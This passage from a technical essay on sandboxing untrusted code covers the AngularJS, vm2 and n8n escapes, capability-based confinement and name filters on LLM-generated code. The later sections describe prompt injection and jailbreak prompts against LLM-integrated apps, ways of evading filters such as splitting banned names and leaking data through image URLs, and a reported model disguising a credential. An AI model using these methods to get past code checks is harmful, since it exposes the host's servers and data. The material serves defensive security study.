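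This is consistent with the maintainers' own description of RestrictedPython as "not a sandbox system or a secured environment". They write that rewriting the code is not enough, and that the host must also limit the libraries and supply a suitable policy. Plone runs scripts from people who have access to a site's management pages, and a hole every year or so may be an acceptable risk there. It may not be acceptable for the wholesaler, whose supplier can influence a chart through a product description.

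### Why AngularJS removed its sandbox

The developers of AngularJS discovered that a warning in the documentation may not be enough. AngularJS was a widely used framework for building web pages from templates, which could contain small expressions such as `{{ price * quantity }}`. The framework checked these expressions to keep them from accessing the rest of JavaScript. tutorialcoders' *Angular 1.6* (2016) reproduces the team's explanation that it added this sandbox to discourage developers from putting too much program logic into templates, where it is hard to test.

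Some websites inserted text from users into their AngularJS templates. A user could then submit an expression, and if it got past the sandbox, it ran as JavaScript in other people's browsers. Researchers published a series of bypasses. Google's *AngularJS expression sandbox bypass* mentions one that the AngularJS team patched in version 1.2.0, another in 1.5.0 and several in between. Google, which ran a reward programme for security flaws, did not count the bypasses as vulnerabilities because the team had never offered the sandbox as a security feature.

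In September 2016 the team announced that it would remove the sandbox, and it did so in version 1.6.0 that December. It regretted having patched the sandbox, because each patch had suggested to developers that they could rely on it for security. The team's benchmarks showed that removing the sandbox made complex expressions parse about 14% faster and the compressed library 734 bytes smaller.

The team's other reason, given in AngularJS's *Security*, is that an attacker who controls a template can do harm even if the sandbox works perfectly. *Security* refers to an attack on Plunker, a code-sharing site, that could steal users' session tokens. An expression has to be able to use the data and functions that the page provides to its templates, and these may be what the attacker wants, as the wholesaler's prices would be.

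The AngularJS team advised developers never to build templates from users' text. This was good advice for AngularJS applications, where users only had to supply data. The wholesaler can't follow it, because its chart feature exists to run code from an untrusted source.

### vm2

Node.js runs JavaScript on servers, and many Node.js applications have relied on a library called vm2 to run untrusted code. The CyberSec Guru's *Security Alert* reports that vm2 has about a million downloads a week and that more than 200,000 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub use it.

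The library gives the guest its own copies of JavaScript's built-in objects and wraps host objects in proxies that intercept every use of them. This is stronger than a name filter because it controls the objects themselves, whatever the guest calls them. But the host and guest still run in the same process, and every path between them needs a wrapper. If one host object reaches the guest without a proxy, its `constructor` property can lead to the host's `Function` and from there to the rest of the server, much as `prices` leads to the rest of a Python program.

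The CyberSec Guru lists seven escapes from vm2 in 2022 and 2023. After the last, in July 2023, the maintainer, Patrik Simek, announced that he would discontinue the project. It returned in October 2025 with version 3.10.0, which fixed all the known problems, according to HackingPassion's *vm2 sandbox escape*. In January 2026 Semgrep's *New Sandbox Escape Affecting Popular nodejs Sandbox library vm2* (2026) reported another critical escape, through promises, which are JavaScript's objects for results that are not ready yet.

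In May Simek published a larger batch. CSO Online's *13 new critical holes in JavaScript sandbox allow execution of arbitrary code* (2026) reports thirteen critical flaws and recommends updating to version 3.11.2, while HackingPassion lists twelve advisories. Simek had found these flaws himself or coordinated the work on them, so the number partly reflects closer inspection and does not show that vm2 was getting worse.

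One of the flaws appeared only in a new version of Node.js, version 25, with a new way for WebAssembly to handle errors, according to Simek's advisory, quoted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Critical vm2 sandbox bug lets attackers execute code on hosts*. Van Rossum had warned in 2002 that every change to Python was a potential security hole, and vm2 has to keep up with changes to both JavaScript and Node.js. It has also continued to support versions as old as Node.js 6, which lack newer isolation methods that HackingPassion thinks would have made vm2 safer.

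### Quotation marks and backticks in n8n

Many companies use n8n to connect their other software, for example to copy new orders from an email account into a database. Users can enter short JavaScript expressions in its forms, such as one that changes an address to lowercase, and n8n runs them on its server. The server also stores the passwords and keys for the connected services.

To contain these expressions, n8n limited the available global functions, parsed each expression and rewrote parts of it. It also had a blocklist of property names, including `constructor` and `prototype`. Cohen (2026), in *n8n Sandbox Escape*, an account by the security company Pillar Security, calls this design sophisticated but describes a gap in how it read names. JavaScript programmers can write a fixed property name in two ways:

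```js
order['total']
order[`total`]
```

In JavaScript, a property name can be written in quotes or between backticks, but a parser records the first form as a string and the second as a template literal. n8n's filter compared strings with its blocklist and added a run-time check when the name came from a variable. It did neither for template literals, so a user could get a banned name past the filter by writing it between backticks.

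According to Cohen's timeline, Pillar reported the flaw on 21 December 2025 and n8n released a fix two days later. On 24 December Pillar found that the fix dealt with backticks but missed some other ways to reach a banned property. n8n released a fuller fix in version 2.4.0 in January 2026, and Pillar published its account on 4 February. Pillar gave the flaws a severity score of 10 out of 10 because anyone who could edit a workflow could use them to take over the server.

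The run-time check that Maffeis and colleagues designed in 2009 would have caught the name in backticks. n8n's filter needed a separate rule for each way of writing a name, and it had none for backticks, so it let the name through. Cohen recommends that developers examine every kind of element in the syntax tree. He also recommends that they consider separate processes or other isolation, because he expects rewriting will always have edge cases.

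People often write n8n expressions by hand, so the case says little about how often a language model would produce such code.

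## Granting objects instead of banning names, 2008 to 2026

Most of the filters described so far gave guest code nearly everything a program can normally reach, then tried to remove the dangerous parts. A host can instead give the guest only the functions its task requires. Engineers developed this approach for computers that ran several people's programs at once, long before web pages had scripts.

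Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966, according to *Early Capability Architectures*. In their design, the operating system keeps a list for each computation. Each entry points to one object, such as a block of memory, and records what the computation may do with it, such as read it but not change it. Programs refer to objects by their position in the list, so a program with three entries has no way to refer to any object beyond those three.

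Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), describe a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use the object named on it. They also recommend least privilege (giving each program only the powers its job requires) and fail-safe defaults (refusing access unless a rule permits it).

They argue for refusing by default because it makes mistakes easier to notice. If someone forgets to list a permission, the system refuses something it should allow, and a user soon complains. A forgotten prohibition lets the system allow something it should refuse, and normal use may never reveal the mistake. On the wholesaler's page, a missing permission might leave a chart without labels, while a missing prohibition could let the widget send the prices away with the chart still looking perfect. Blancura's designers followed the same principle when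 they replaced ADsafe's blocklist of properties with an allowlist.

The difference between a name and a capability also appears in everyday software. Van Cutsem, in *Object-capability security for JavaScript applications*, compares two Unix commands that copy a file:

```sh
cp in.txt out.txt
cat < in.txt > out.txt
```

The `cp` program receives two names and opens the files itself, so it needs permission to open files. In the second line, the command shell opens both files and passes them to `cat` already open. Unix normally gives `cat` all the user's permissions, but this command would still work if `cat` could not open any files itself.

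### A chart widget with two functions

In a programming language, a reference to an object can serve as the ticket. Van Cutsem lists what this requires. Programs must not be able to forge references, for example by turning a number into a memory address. Objects must be able to keep their own references private, and the language must not give every program access to anything powerful. A program can then obtain an object in only three ways:

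- **Creation:** the program makes the object itself.
- **Endowment:** whoever creates the program gives it the object at the start.
- **Transfer:** other code that already has the object passes it along.

Python does not meet the requirement for privacy, because a guest can get from a list to its class and eventually to the server's functions. JavaScript comes closer, because other code cannot read a function's local variables. The wholesaler can use this to hide the price table behind a function:

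```js
// The host
const prices = new Map([["Jan", 412], ["Feb", 398], ["Mar", 405]]);
const getPrice = (month) => prices.get(month);

// The guest
function widget(drawBar, getPrice) {
  for (const month of ["Jan", "Feb", "Mar"]) {
    drawBar(month, getPrice(month));
  }
}
```

The host calls `widget` with two functions, one that draws a bar inside the chart's box and one that looks up a price. If the language gives the widget nothing else except harmless operations such as arithmetic, the widget can read prices and draw, but it cannot send a request or read the cookie. An application grants access in the same way when it gives a model a fixed set of tools to call.

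Joining "fe" and "tch" still produces the text "fetch", but the widget can no longer use that text to get the function. Program 3 could because `window` was in scope, and `window` returns the function for any name it is given. This widget has no such object. If it passes "fetch" to `getPrice`, it gets `undefined`, because the price table has no entry with that name.

The host can also grant less than it has. It could wrap `getPrice` in a function that rounds every price, or in one that answers only for this year. To lend a function temporarily, it can use a wrapper that Van Cutsem calls a caretaker:

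```js
function lend(target) {
  return {
    use: (x) => target(x),
    revoke: () => { target = null; }
  };
}

const loan = lend(getPrice);
widget(drawBar, loan.use);
loan.revoke();
```

The widget receives `use` but not `revoke`. When the host calls `revoke`, any saved copy of `use` stops working, although the widget keeps any prices it has already read. This works well when `getPrice` returns a number. If it returned an object with a supplier's details, the widget could keep using that object after the host had revoked the function. Van Cutsem's answer is a membrane, which also wraps every object that passes through the wrapper, so that the host can revoke access to them all at once.

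None of this is safe in ordinary JavaScript. The widget could get `Function` from `drawBar.constructor` and use it to run code with access to the global object. It could also change a built-in method that the host relies on:

```js
let stolen;
Map.prototype.get = function () { stolen = this; };
getPrice("Jan");   // stolen is now the whole price table
```

A capability design for JavaScript therefore has to close these routes before the host grants anything.

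### Google's Caja

In *Caja*, Miller, Samuel and colleagues at Google (2008) described a subset of JavaScript that granted objects to code instead of banning names. They wanted websites to be able to include active content from other people. Many sites removed all scripts from such content, which Miller and colleagues said would "disinfect the patient but leave a corpse". They also objected to desktop computers running programs with all of the user's authority. A game of solitaire can delete the user's files without exploiting any bug, although it doesn't need those files to run.

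Samuel already had a prototype for adding extensions to Google Calendar, as *Google Caja*, a developer's account of the project, recalls. The team used his JavaScript parser to build a translator that checked each guest program and then rewrote it. The translator turned the program into a function and replaced each variable that the program used but did not define with a property of an object called `imports`:

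```js
// The guest's code
drawBar("Jan", 412);

// The rewritten code, in outline
function (imports) {
  imports.drawBar("Jan", 412);
}
```

The host fills `imports`. If the host leaves out `fetch`, a guest that calls it gets an error, much as an FBJS application did when Facebook supplied no object under a prefixed name. Caja applied this principle to the whole program, so a guest's authority came only from the references the host passed in.

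Caja also froze functions and the built-in objects that all guests share, so nobody could change their properties. Guests could not replace `get`, or exchange messages through a shared function as two Facebook applications written in FBJS could. Miller and colleagues give the example of a page with one module that shows the weather and another that can access the user's bank account. The host can let the modules communicate by giving both the same changeable object, but they cannot set up a connection themselves.

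The word `this` again needed special rules. If a function used `this` as a method would, Caja let programs call it only on its own object. This stopped a guest from copying such a method and calling it elsewhere, which had been possible with people.com's `right`.

Caja still banned some names. It rejected any name ending in two underscores, partly because Firefox's `__proto__` gave guests too much access and partly because Caja kept its own records under such names. It also removed `eval`, but offered a version that a host could permit because it ran text with only the imports the caller supplied.

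Programmers could write for Caja in several styles. Cajita, the smallest subset, left out `this`. The later Valija looked much more like ordinary JavaScript, and Caja translated it into Cajita. MySpace and Yahoo both deployed an early version of Caja in 2008. MySpace's filter had previously tried to remove scripts by searching for words. Google used Caja for a time to confine users' scripts in Apps Script, its system for automating its office programs.

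### What capability safety guarantees

Caja's designers had explained their principles informally. In *Object Capabilities and Isolation of Untrusted Web Applications* (2010), Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly defined them precisely enough for proofs.

They define a program's authority as an upper limit on what it can read and write in memory. Suppose a program *t* runs and changes the memory from *H* to *K*, and *u* is another program that might run afterwards. A language has authority safety if two conditions always hold:

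1. If *t* writes nothing that *u* has the authority to read, *u*'s authority stays the same.
2. If *t* does write something *u* has the authority to read, then auth(*K*, *u*) ⊆ auth(*H*, *u*) ∪ auth(*H*, *t*) ∪ *New*, where *New* is the authority over objects created in the meantime.

In other words, *u* can gain only what *t* already had or has just made. A widget that can read the March price might leave that price where another widget will find it, but it can't leave the login cookie there because it never had access to the cookie.

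Maffeis and colleagues proved that, in any language with authority safety, a host can isolate guests that run one after another. If no guest starts with authority to write anything a later guest may read, or with authority over anything on a forbidden list, then no guest will influence a later one or touch a forbidden item. The host only has to arrange these starting conditions, because the language keeps the guests isolated after that.

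Capability safety is a stricter property. A program's authority must come entirely from the references it holds, and each reference can provide only what the program could reach by following it from object to object. A program can connect two existing objects only if it could already reach both. The researchers proved that every capability-safe language is also authority-safe.

They also proved authority safety for a descendant of their 2009 blocklist language with read-only built-in objects. Guests in that language can still use global variables by name, so what they can do depends on what those variables contain when the code runs. The researchers saw no useful way to describe this in terms of capabilities. With capabilities, the host can work out a guest's authority from the references it gives the guest.

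The proof of capability safety for Caja covers a simplified version of Cajita in which every property access goes through one of two functions, `getPub` for reading and `setPub` for writing. Both refuse any property that isn't on an allowlist. The proof requires that `getPub` never return `eval`, `Function`, the four methods that can return the global object, or any built-in function that can change its own `this`.

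Someone therefore still has to identify the dangerous built-in functions, but the standard defines a fixed set of them, whereas guests can write endlessly many programs. Google had published no formal specification of Cajita, so the researchers worked out its rules from the code. They proved that the design, as they understood it, was safe, but did not prove that Google had implemented it correctly.

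### Where an allowed object leads

An allowlist of names differs from a set of capabilities, although both refuse everything by default. The host uses an allowlist to choose which names a guest may write, but what the guest can reach also depends on the objects those names refer to.

Maffeis and colleagues found a flaw in ADsafe while studying authority. Its library let advertisements call `dom.text` to create text for the page. But when an advertisement passed it a list, the function returned an object containing a real page element. The advertisement could then use the element's `ownerDocument` property to reach the whole document and send the visitor to another site. Crockford promptly fixed this and two other flaws the researchers had found.

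The wholesaler could make a similar mistake by storing its prices in an ordinary object instead of a `Map`:

```js
const prices = { Jan: 412, Feb: 398 };
const getPrice = (month) => prices[month];

getPrice("constructor");   // the built-in function Object
```

The host meant to grant access to some numbers, but every ordinary object inherits a `constructor` property. In unprotected JavaScript the guest can follow that property to `Object`, then to `Function`, and run any code. The guest's program contains neither a dangerous call nor a square bracket. A filter for the word `constructor` would stop this version but miss a version that assembled the word from pieces, because the host's own code performs the computed property access.

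To judge whether an object is safe to grant, the host has to trace every property and result the guest can get from it. Rhodes, Disney and Flanagan, in *Dynamic Detection of Object Capability Violations Through Model Checking* (2014), show how easily programmers overlook a route. In one example, an object has a property `locked` set to true, and its method returns a secret only if `this.locked` is false. Freezing the object does not protect the secret, because a guest can call the method with `this` set to an object of its own in which `locked` is false.

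Another of their methods stores a secret in `this.temp`, then replaces it with zero before finishing. But if the guest supplies a proxy as `this`, the first assignment runs the guest's code and passes it the secret before the method overwrites it.

Their tool, DOCaT, searches for such leaks by replacing the untrusted code with a proxy that reads every property it can reach, calls every function and explores whatever comes back. If the host's program makes a decision based on a value from the guest, DOCaT tries both outcomes. It then highlights the lines of code that created the leaked objects. Unlike a name filter, it examines the host's code, which the wholesaler can test before running any guest code.

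Programmers can also write wrappers that leave less to check. ADsafe's `dom.tag` was supposed to create page elements the library considered safe, but not scripts. It compared the requested element type with "script" and then passed the guest's original value to the browser. An object whose `toString` result changed between calls got past this check, as a similar object had in FBJS. Maffeis and colleagues suggest using the guest's value only to look up an entry in a table of permitted types and passing that entry to the browser, so that the browser receives only a value the host wrote.

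### Hardened JavaScript

Caja had to insert many of its checks because the JavaScript of 2008 had no way to freeze an object. The next version of the standard added `Object.freeze` and strict mode. Rhodes and colleagues consider capability programming almost impossible in the older language but possible in strict mode without further changes to the language.

Hardened JavaScript builds on these features. It is a subset of strict-mode JavaScript in which the built-in objects are frozen and code has no powerful global objects by default. The host runs each guest in a compartment, which has its own global object but shares the frozen built-ins with the others. For the chart widget, the code might look like this in outline:

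```js
lockdown();   // freezes the built-in objects
const box = new Compartment({
  drawBar: harden(drawBar),
  getPrice: harden(getPrice)
});
box.evaluate(widgetCode);
```

The two functions are the compartment's endowments. The widget can call `drawBar` and `getPrice`, but `fetch` and `document` are not defined inside the compartment. The `harden` function freezes an object and everything reachable through its properties. `Object.freeze` alone isn't enough, because an object's methods are also objects, and it leaves them changeable.

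Van Cutsem demonstrates the design with a log that two modules share. One module, Alice, should only write to it, and the other, Bob, should only read it. The program first gives both modules the whole log, which lets Bob misuse it in several ways.

| What Bob does | Why it works | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Adds false entries | Bob has the whole log, including `write` | Give Bob only `read` |
| Deletes every entry | `read` returns the log's own list | Return a copy of the list |
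| Replaces the log's `write` method | Anyone with the log can change it | Harden the log |
| Replaces the `push` method of all lists | Every module shares the same built-ins | Run Bob in a compartment |

Hardened JavaScript provides the tools for the last two defences. But no language can determine that Bob should only read the log, or that `read` should return a copy, so the programmer has to think of both.

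In late 2022, according to Van Cutsem, compartments were still at stage 1 of the process for changing the JavaScript standard, where stage 4 means finished. A related proposal, ShadowRealms, had reached stage 3. It would give each guest its own copies of the built-in objects, like an iframe without a page.

Companies put these ideas to use without waiting for the standard. Moddable used compartments to let people write scripts for household devices, and MetaMask, which makes a cryptocurrency wallet, used a tool called LavaMoat to confine plug-ins. LavaMoat puts each outside package in an application into its own compartment and generates a file listing the authority each package needs, which gives reviewers a short list to examine. Someone has to read that file, because if a package already contains malicious code, the file will also list the authority that code uses.

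### Speed, compatibility and upkeep

Critics have often objected that confining code within a language slows it down. Finifter and colleagues measured this slowdown in Firefox 3.5 with two small programs that mostly read or wrote properties.

| Translator | Slowdown on reads | Slowdown on writes |
|---|---|---|
| Cajita | 21% | 20% |
| Valija | 1493% | 1000% |
| Microsoft Web Sandbox | 1217% | 634% |

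Valija and Web Sandbox called a separate function every time a program accessed a property, which kept the browser from turning the access into fast machine code. Valija therefore took about sixteen times as long as ordinary JavaScript to read a property. Cajita was much faster because its translator put most of the check directly into the program at each access.

These are close to worst cases, since real programs also do other work. Users wouldn't notice the delay in a chart with twelve bars, but they might if the widget had to sort a hundred thousand sales records. Hardened JavaScript should avoid most of this slowdown because the browser enforces the freezing, but the 2010 figures don't measure that improvement.

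The table also shows that Valija accepted most existing programs but ran them slowly. Cajita differed too much from ordinary JavaScript for programmers to move existing programs to it easily, so they had to write new code. The choice between them matters less for generated code, because the host can describe the permitted language and the two functions in its prompt. Existing chart libraries remain a problem, but the wholesaler can run such a library as part of the host and let the widget use it only through `drawBar`.

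Maintenance is a more serious problem. Google archived Caja in 2021 and pointed users to its Closure tools, which include filters for cleaning HTML but don't help a site that wants to run other people's scripts. In January 2019 developers on Caja's mailing list discussed the public disclosure of bugs in Hardened JavaScript, then called SES.

The proxies in vm2 are a kind of membrane, and researchers were still finding gaps in them in 2026. A capability design removes the need to guess how a guest might spell a name, but maintainers must still keep the wrappers and frozen objects correct as JavaScript changes. A property allowlist like Cajita's makes this easier, though they still have to attend to new syntax.

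### Harm within the grant

A guest can also do damage with what the host gave it, if a granted function can do more than the host intended. Suppose `drawBar` inserts its label into the page as HTML. The widget can then supply a label containing an image whose web address includes the prices, and the browser will send them to that address when it tries to load the image. The wholesaler can prevent this by treating labels as plain text.

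If a widget needs fresh prices, the host should offer a function that reloads the price table from the company's own server. Granting `fetch` instead would let the widget contact any address. Developers under pressure may still grant `fetch` because it is quicker, and no capability system can stop them. But the decision is visible in one line of the host's code, where a reviewer can question it.

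Even a narrow grant doesn't guarantee that the widget's chart is accurate. A supplier whose product description influences the model might get it to write a widget that draws that supplier's bars slightly too short. The widget would need only `drawBar` and `getPrice`, the same two functions a correct chart uses.

Capabilities also don't limit how long a guest runs or how much memory it uses. A widget containing `while (true) {}` calls no function, yet it can freeze the page. The isolation theorem of Maffeis and colleagues doesn't rule this out. If one guest never finishes, the theorem still holds, because the later guests never start and so the first cannot influence them. To stop such a widget, the host needs a limit enforced from outside the guest's language, for instance by a browser or operating system that can end the whole process.

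## Name filters on code written by language models, 2023 to 2026

The first tools that made it easy to run model-written code seldom limited what the code could access. In 2023, LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, offered functions that answered questions about a table of data. LangChain put the user's question into a prompt, a model wrote Python to work out the answer, and LangChain ran the code with `exec`, Python's function for running text as code. Instead of asking about the data, a user could ask for a program that printed the server's passwords.

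*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) lists five flaws in LangChain from that year, each with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. (RCE, or remote code execution, means running code of one's choice on someone else's computer.) It describes four of them as "Execute code without checking". The fifth, which other people had found first, was in a function that used `eval` while loading a saved prompt from a file, so an attacker only had to supply the file.

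### Attacks on frameworks and applications

Other frameworks had flaws like LangChain's. Liu and colleagues examined 11 frameworks with a program called LLMSmith, which starts from functions that run code, such as `exec`, and traces their callers back through the source code until it reaches a function meant for application developers. They found 51 such routes and could run code of their choice through 44 of them. They counted 20 separate flaws, and the frameworks' developers confirmed 17.

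LLMSmith finds files to examine by searching their text for function names, as the wholesaler's filter does. The search works well for this purpose because a framework's developers have no reason to hide a call to `exec`.

The researchers then attacked 51 public web applications that probably used vulnerable frameworks. A language model can produce a plausible result without running any code, so they first asked each application for answers that a model could not easily guess, such as the hash of a random string. Twenty applications passed this test. The researchers ran their own commands on the servers of 16 applications and took full control of 14. In one more, they could run their own database commands.

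Few of the 16 had any restriction on the code itself. Seven ran the researchers' commands after a plain request. Another seven needed a prompt that got the model to ignore its instructions or its training to refuse. The researchers had to write the code in an unusual way to get it past a restriction in only two.

The prompts themselves gave some accidental protection. PandasAI, a library that answers questions about tables, surrounds the user's question with a long description of the data and the required output. According to Liu and colleagues, the model often missed a short malicious request in this text and wrote an ordinary program instead. An attacker could overcome this by rewording the request.

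The attacks failed on 34 applications, mostly because the application was broken or did not run code. The researchers credit a protective measure for only two of the failures. Both applications ran the generated Python in the user's browser, so the code had no server to attack. The researchers did not attribute any failure to a filter, although they left six unexplained.

These numbers don't measure how common the problem was among all applications, because the researchers looked for ones that were likely to be vulnerable. They succeeded on 14 of the 24 applications whose source code they could read, but only 3 of the other 27. A filter whose list is secret may therefore take longer to bypass, though an attacker can still learn a good deal from its error messages.

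### The filter in PandasAI

PandasAI does nearly the same job as the wholesaler's chart feature. Its developers did more to protect it than LangChain's did, restricting the keywords and functions that generated code could use. Liu and colleagues praise this as a sign of good security awareness, but in 2023 they got around the restrictions using Python's introspection. They also found that the sandbox let generated code read and write files without evading the name filter.

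LlamaIndex, another framework, had no check at first and added one after the researchers reported the problem. They also bypassed this check, using a third-party library that it allowed.

A Python module that imports another module keeps a reference to it. If a host permits the data library pandas, and pandas has imported `os`, generated code may be able to reach `os` through pandas without importing it. NVIDIA found the same kind of weakness in PandasAI in 2024. In capability design terms, the host had granted far more than the data functions it intended.

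The repairs to PandasAI took nearly two years:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | An outside researcher publicly reports a first problem |
| June 2024 | NVIDIA reports further problems to the maintainers |
| July 2024 | The maintainers release a fix for NVIDIA's demonstration |
| 20 November 2024 | The maintainers confirm that the fix covers the demonstration |
| 25 November 2024 | NVIDIA sends a new demonstration that gets past the fix |
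| February 2025 | The flaw receives a public identifier, CVE-2024-12366 |

One of NVIDIA's demonstration programs first added a name to the sandbox's list of permitted attributes, which the generated code could change. It then decoded the name of its target module from bytes. Stinner had faced the first problem in pysandbox, and Samy had used the second technique on MySpace. The 2009 design by Maffeis and colleagues prevented both.

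In this demonstration, NVIDIA replaced the language model with a few lines of code that always returned the same program. This is a useful test of whether a filter confines generated code, because the result does not depend on how often a real model would write that program.

### How strangers and retries change the problem

When a website runs code written by a language model, an attacker can make it run malicious code by influencing the model, without writing the code. *Generative AI Models* (2024), a guide for companies and public authorities, describes a website that solves mathematical problems by having a model write a program and then running it. A visitor could phrase a "problem" so that the program encrypts a connected database or returns its contents. The site's developers may have expected visitors to enter only mathematical problems.

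Liu and colleagues point out that this lowers the skill an attacker needs, because the attack can consist entirely of ordinary language. Filtering the request instead of the code is also hard. Many different sentences can lead a model to write the same program, so a list of forbidden phrases has even more gaps than a list of forbidden functions.

The other change is that the model tries again when its code is rejected. Suppose it writes a widget that calls `fetch` to load fresh prices, and the host rejects the code with an error that `fetch` is banned. Programmers often get similar errors when an old browser lacks a function, and they usually switch to another function that does the same job. A model that has learned from their code may do likewise and use `XMLHttpRequest`. If the host bans that too, the model may load an image from an address that sends the request to the same server. Each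 version is a reasonable response to being told only that a certain name is unavailable.

Unlike the model that disguised a credential in OpenAI's report, a model can get past a name filter without intending to, while only trying to fix its program. Neither Liu and colleagues nor NVIDIA measured how often this happens, so the size of the problem is unknown.

The earlier calculation for repeated attacks applies to retries too. Suppose a filter catches 79% of harmful programs and the host allows ten attempts. If each attempt independently had a 21% chance of passing, then

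> P(at least one passes) = 1 − 0.79¹⁰ ≈ 0.91.

The filter would stop about four out of five programs, but with ten programs there would be a 91% chance that at least one got through.

The attempts are unlikely to be independent, however, so the 91% is not a forecast for any real application. A name filter always gives the same verdict on the same code, so submitting `fetch(url)` ten times is no better than submitting it once. If the model uses only ordinary forms that are all on the list, the true chance of getting past the filter could be close to zero. The chance rises if each error message leads the model to try something new, which is the purpose of the message.

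The host can make accidental evasion less likely by explaining the rule instead of naming the banned function. It could reply that widgets may not contact any server and should get prices by calling `getPrice`. A model whose only task is to produce a working chart then doesn't need another way to send a request. The host can also stop after two or three rejections and show the employee an error. Neither step helps if a supplier's text contains an instruction to send the prices out, because explaining the rule doesn't remove that instruction.

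### Why developers still use filters

Some developers use a name filter without relying on it to contain the code. *forge-sandbox 0.6.0*, whose source code is published on Docs.rs, runs model-written JavaScript in an isolate, a separate instance of Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8. A comment at the top of its checker describes the isolate as "the real security boundary" and gives three reasons for checking the code first: to catch common escape patterns early, to give better error messages, and to keep prompt injection from reaching the running engine. The first two are realistic, but the third is not if it means every prompt injection, since the checker can stop only the forms it recognises.

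The tool offers two versions of the check. One parses the code and examines the syntax tree. The other searches the text for 22 patterns, including `eval(`, `import(`, `__proto__` and `WebAssembly`, but first cleans up the text:

| Step | Example from the tool's tests | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Replace lookalike letters | `eval(` written with a Cyrillic "е" | The checker rejects it |
| Remove comments | `eval/*trick*/("1+1")` | The checker rejects it |
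| Blank out quoted text | `"eval(is bad)"` | The checker accepts it |
| Close gaps before brackets | `eval ("1+1")` | The checker rejects it |

The first step is stricter than it needs to be. JavaScript treats `eval` spelled with a Cyrillic letter as a different name, so that program would fail with an error instead of calling the real `eval`. But the step takes little effort, and a widget containing such a name is suspicious anyway.

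Other choices avoid rejecting harmless programs. The developers banned `process.env` and seven similar names, but not `process.` alone, because ordinary data might have a field called `process`. They also accept `obj.constructor.name`, while Maffeis and colleagues had to ban `constructor` entirely to prove that their filter contained guest code. Blanking out quoted text prevents false alarms in chart titles, but it also hides strings that a program could combine into a banned name. These compromises are sensible in a tool that has an isolate behind the filter, but would be mistakes if the filter were the only defence.

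The error messages are written for a model. If a program doesn't have the required form, the message includes a description of that form, an example and an instruction to wrap the code in it. One of the tool's tests fails if the message no longer mentions the form. A model can use such a message to correct its program on the next attempt, but it might need several attempts after an obscure error from inside the engine.

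TrueFoundry, a company that sells software for managing AI applications, offers a filter that searches models' output for dangerous code in several languages. Its list includes Python's `exec(` and `os.system(`, the shell command `rm -rf`, which deletes whole folders without asking, and the database command `DROP TABLE`. A model might write several of these by accident. The documentation's sample request asks for code to clean up old log files, and a model's answer might delete the wrong folder. A plain text search would probably find the command in that case, because nobody is disguising it.

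The filter also adds little overhead, because it runs inside the company's gateway, which the model's replies already pass through, and calls no other service. It rejects code but, unlike MySpace's filter, never edits it, since an edit could break a working program.

A filter can also be useful when it blocks nothing. TrueFoundry recommends starting in an audit mode, in which the filter only records the name of each pattern it matches and up to 20 characters of the matching text. For the wholesaler, such a log could show that nearly all the flagged widgets used one supplier's data. That would be a good reason to read the supplier's product descriptions, even if the filter had missed some of the widgets that used them.

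The log records only code that matches the list. TrueFoundry's JavaScript patterns cover functions that start other programs on a server but not `fetch`, so a widget that sent the wholesaler's prices to a stranger would not be logged. One of the company's examples of safe code reads a file called `config.json`, and on many servers such files contain passwords. The company warns that obfuscated code may pass and that customers should not rely on the filter alone.

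Convenience also explains why developers rely too much on filters. Liu and colleagues note that conventional sandboxes can be too bulky for a small application and that tight restrictions can break its features. A list of names takes an afternoon to add and breaks very little. But NVIDIA warns that relying on filtering alone gives a false sense of security, as the AngularJS team had already found with its sandbox.

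### A language model as reviewer

A language model can recognise that "fe" and "tch" make `fetch`, and it can often describe what unusual code does. A second model could therefore review each program before the host runs it. Two recent studies tested how well models understand disguised code, although neither tested exactly this use.

*A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 565 files that contained known security flaws. The files were in Python, C, C++ and Solidity, a language for blockchain programs. A model succeeded if it reported a flaw of the right type. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the files using 19 techniques, such as renaming variables and splitting up text, and repeated the test.

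The results on the original files are sobering:

| Language | Files | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solidity | 128 | 29% | 89% (o3-mini) |
| C | 143 | 7% | 29% (DeepSeek-R1) |
| C++ | 84 | 8% | 29% (DeepSeek-V3) |
| Python | 210 | 11% | 27% (GPT-4o) |

The best model missed nearly three quarters of the flaws in plain Python. Results were better for Solidity, which may be partly because the programs were shorter, averaging 35 lines against 223 for Python.

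Rewriting the files had little net effect on the Python totals because it revealed almost as many flaws as it hid. Across all the models and techniques, the model missed a flaw it had previously found in 7.5% of the Python tests and found one it had previously missed in 6.7%. Li and colleagues suggest that some changes removed misleading clues. Detection rates were also low to begin with, and a model that misses most flaws in plain code has few correct detections to lose.

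Some techniques were far more effective than others. The strongest was virtualization, which translates a program into instructions in an invented language and adds an interpreter to run them. The researchers report a success rate against the models of about 80% for virtualization on the C and C++ files, and about 75% for mixing in code from another programming language. A host could reasonably refuse both in a chart widget without understanding the code, because a legitimate chart widget doesn't need its own interpreter.

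When the researchers asked only whether a file contained any flaw, success rates rose by roughly 40% on average, and disguising the code often raised them further. One model went from 39% to 80% on the C files after the variables were renamed. But every file contained a flaw, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that detects flaws from one that flags code too readily, which would also reject the wholesaler's ordinary charts.

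The study also tested two coding agents, GitHub Copilot with GPT-5 and OpenAI's Codex, on a small selection of the files. Both generally did better than the models on their own, except on some of the Python files, though virtualization still hid some of the flaws. Newer models would probably do better still. Finding a subtle mistake in a program is also harder in some ways than noticing that a chart sends data to an unknown address. The figures are therefore a poor estimate of how well a current model would review widgets, but they are a good reason to test one before relying on it.

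Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, did include JavaScript. They gave models short functions in Python and JavaScript and asked for the exact output for a given input. An earlier study had given the same 20 functions to 50 computer science students, so the researchers could compare the two. These are the results for the students and the two best models:

| Version of the code | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SmolLM3-3B | Students |
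|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.8% | 45.0% | 40.5% |
| Meaningless names | 64.2% | 44.0% | 38.7% |
| Misleading names | 51.8% | 34.2% | 38.0% |
| Rearranged order of execution | 57.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% |
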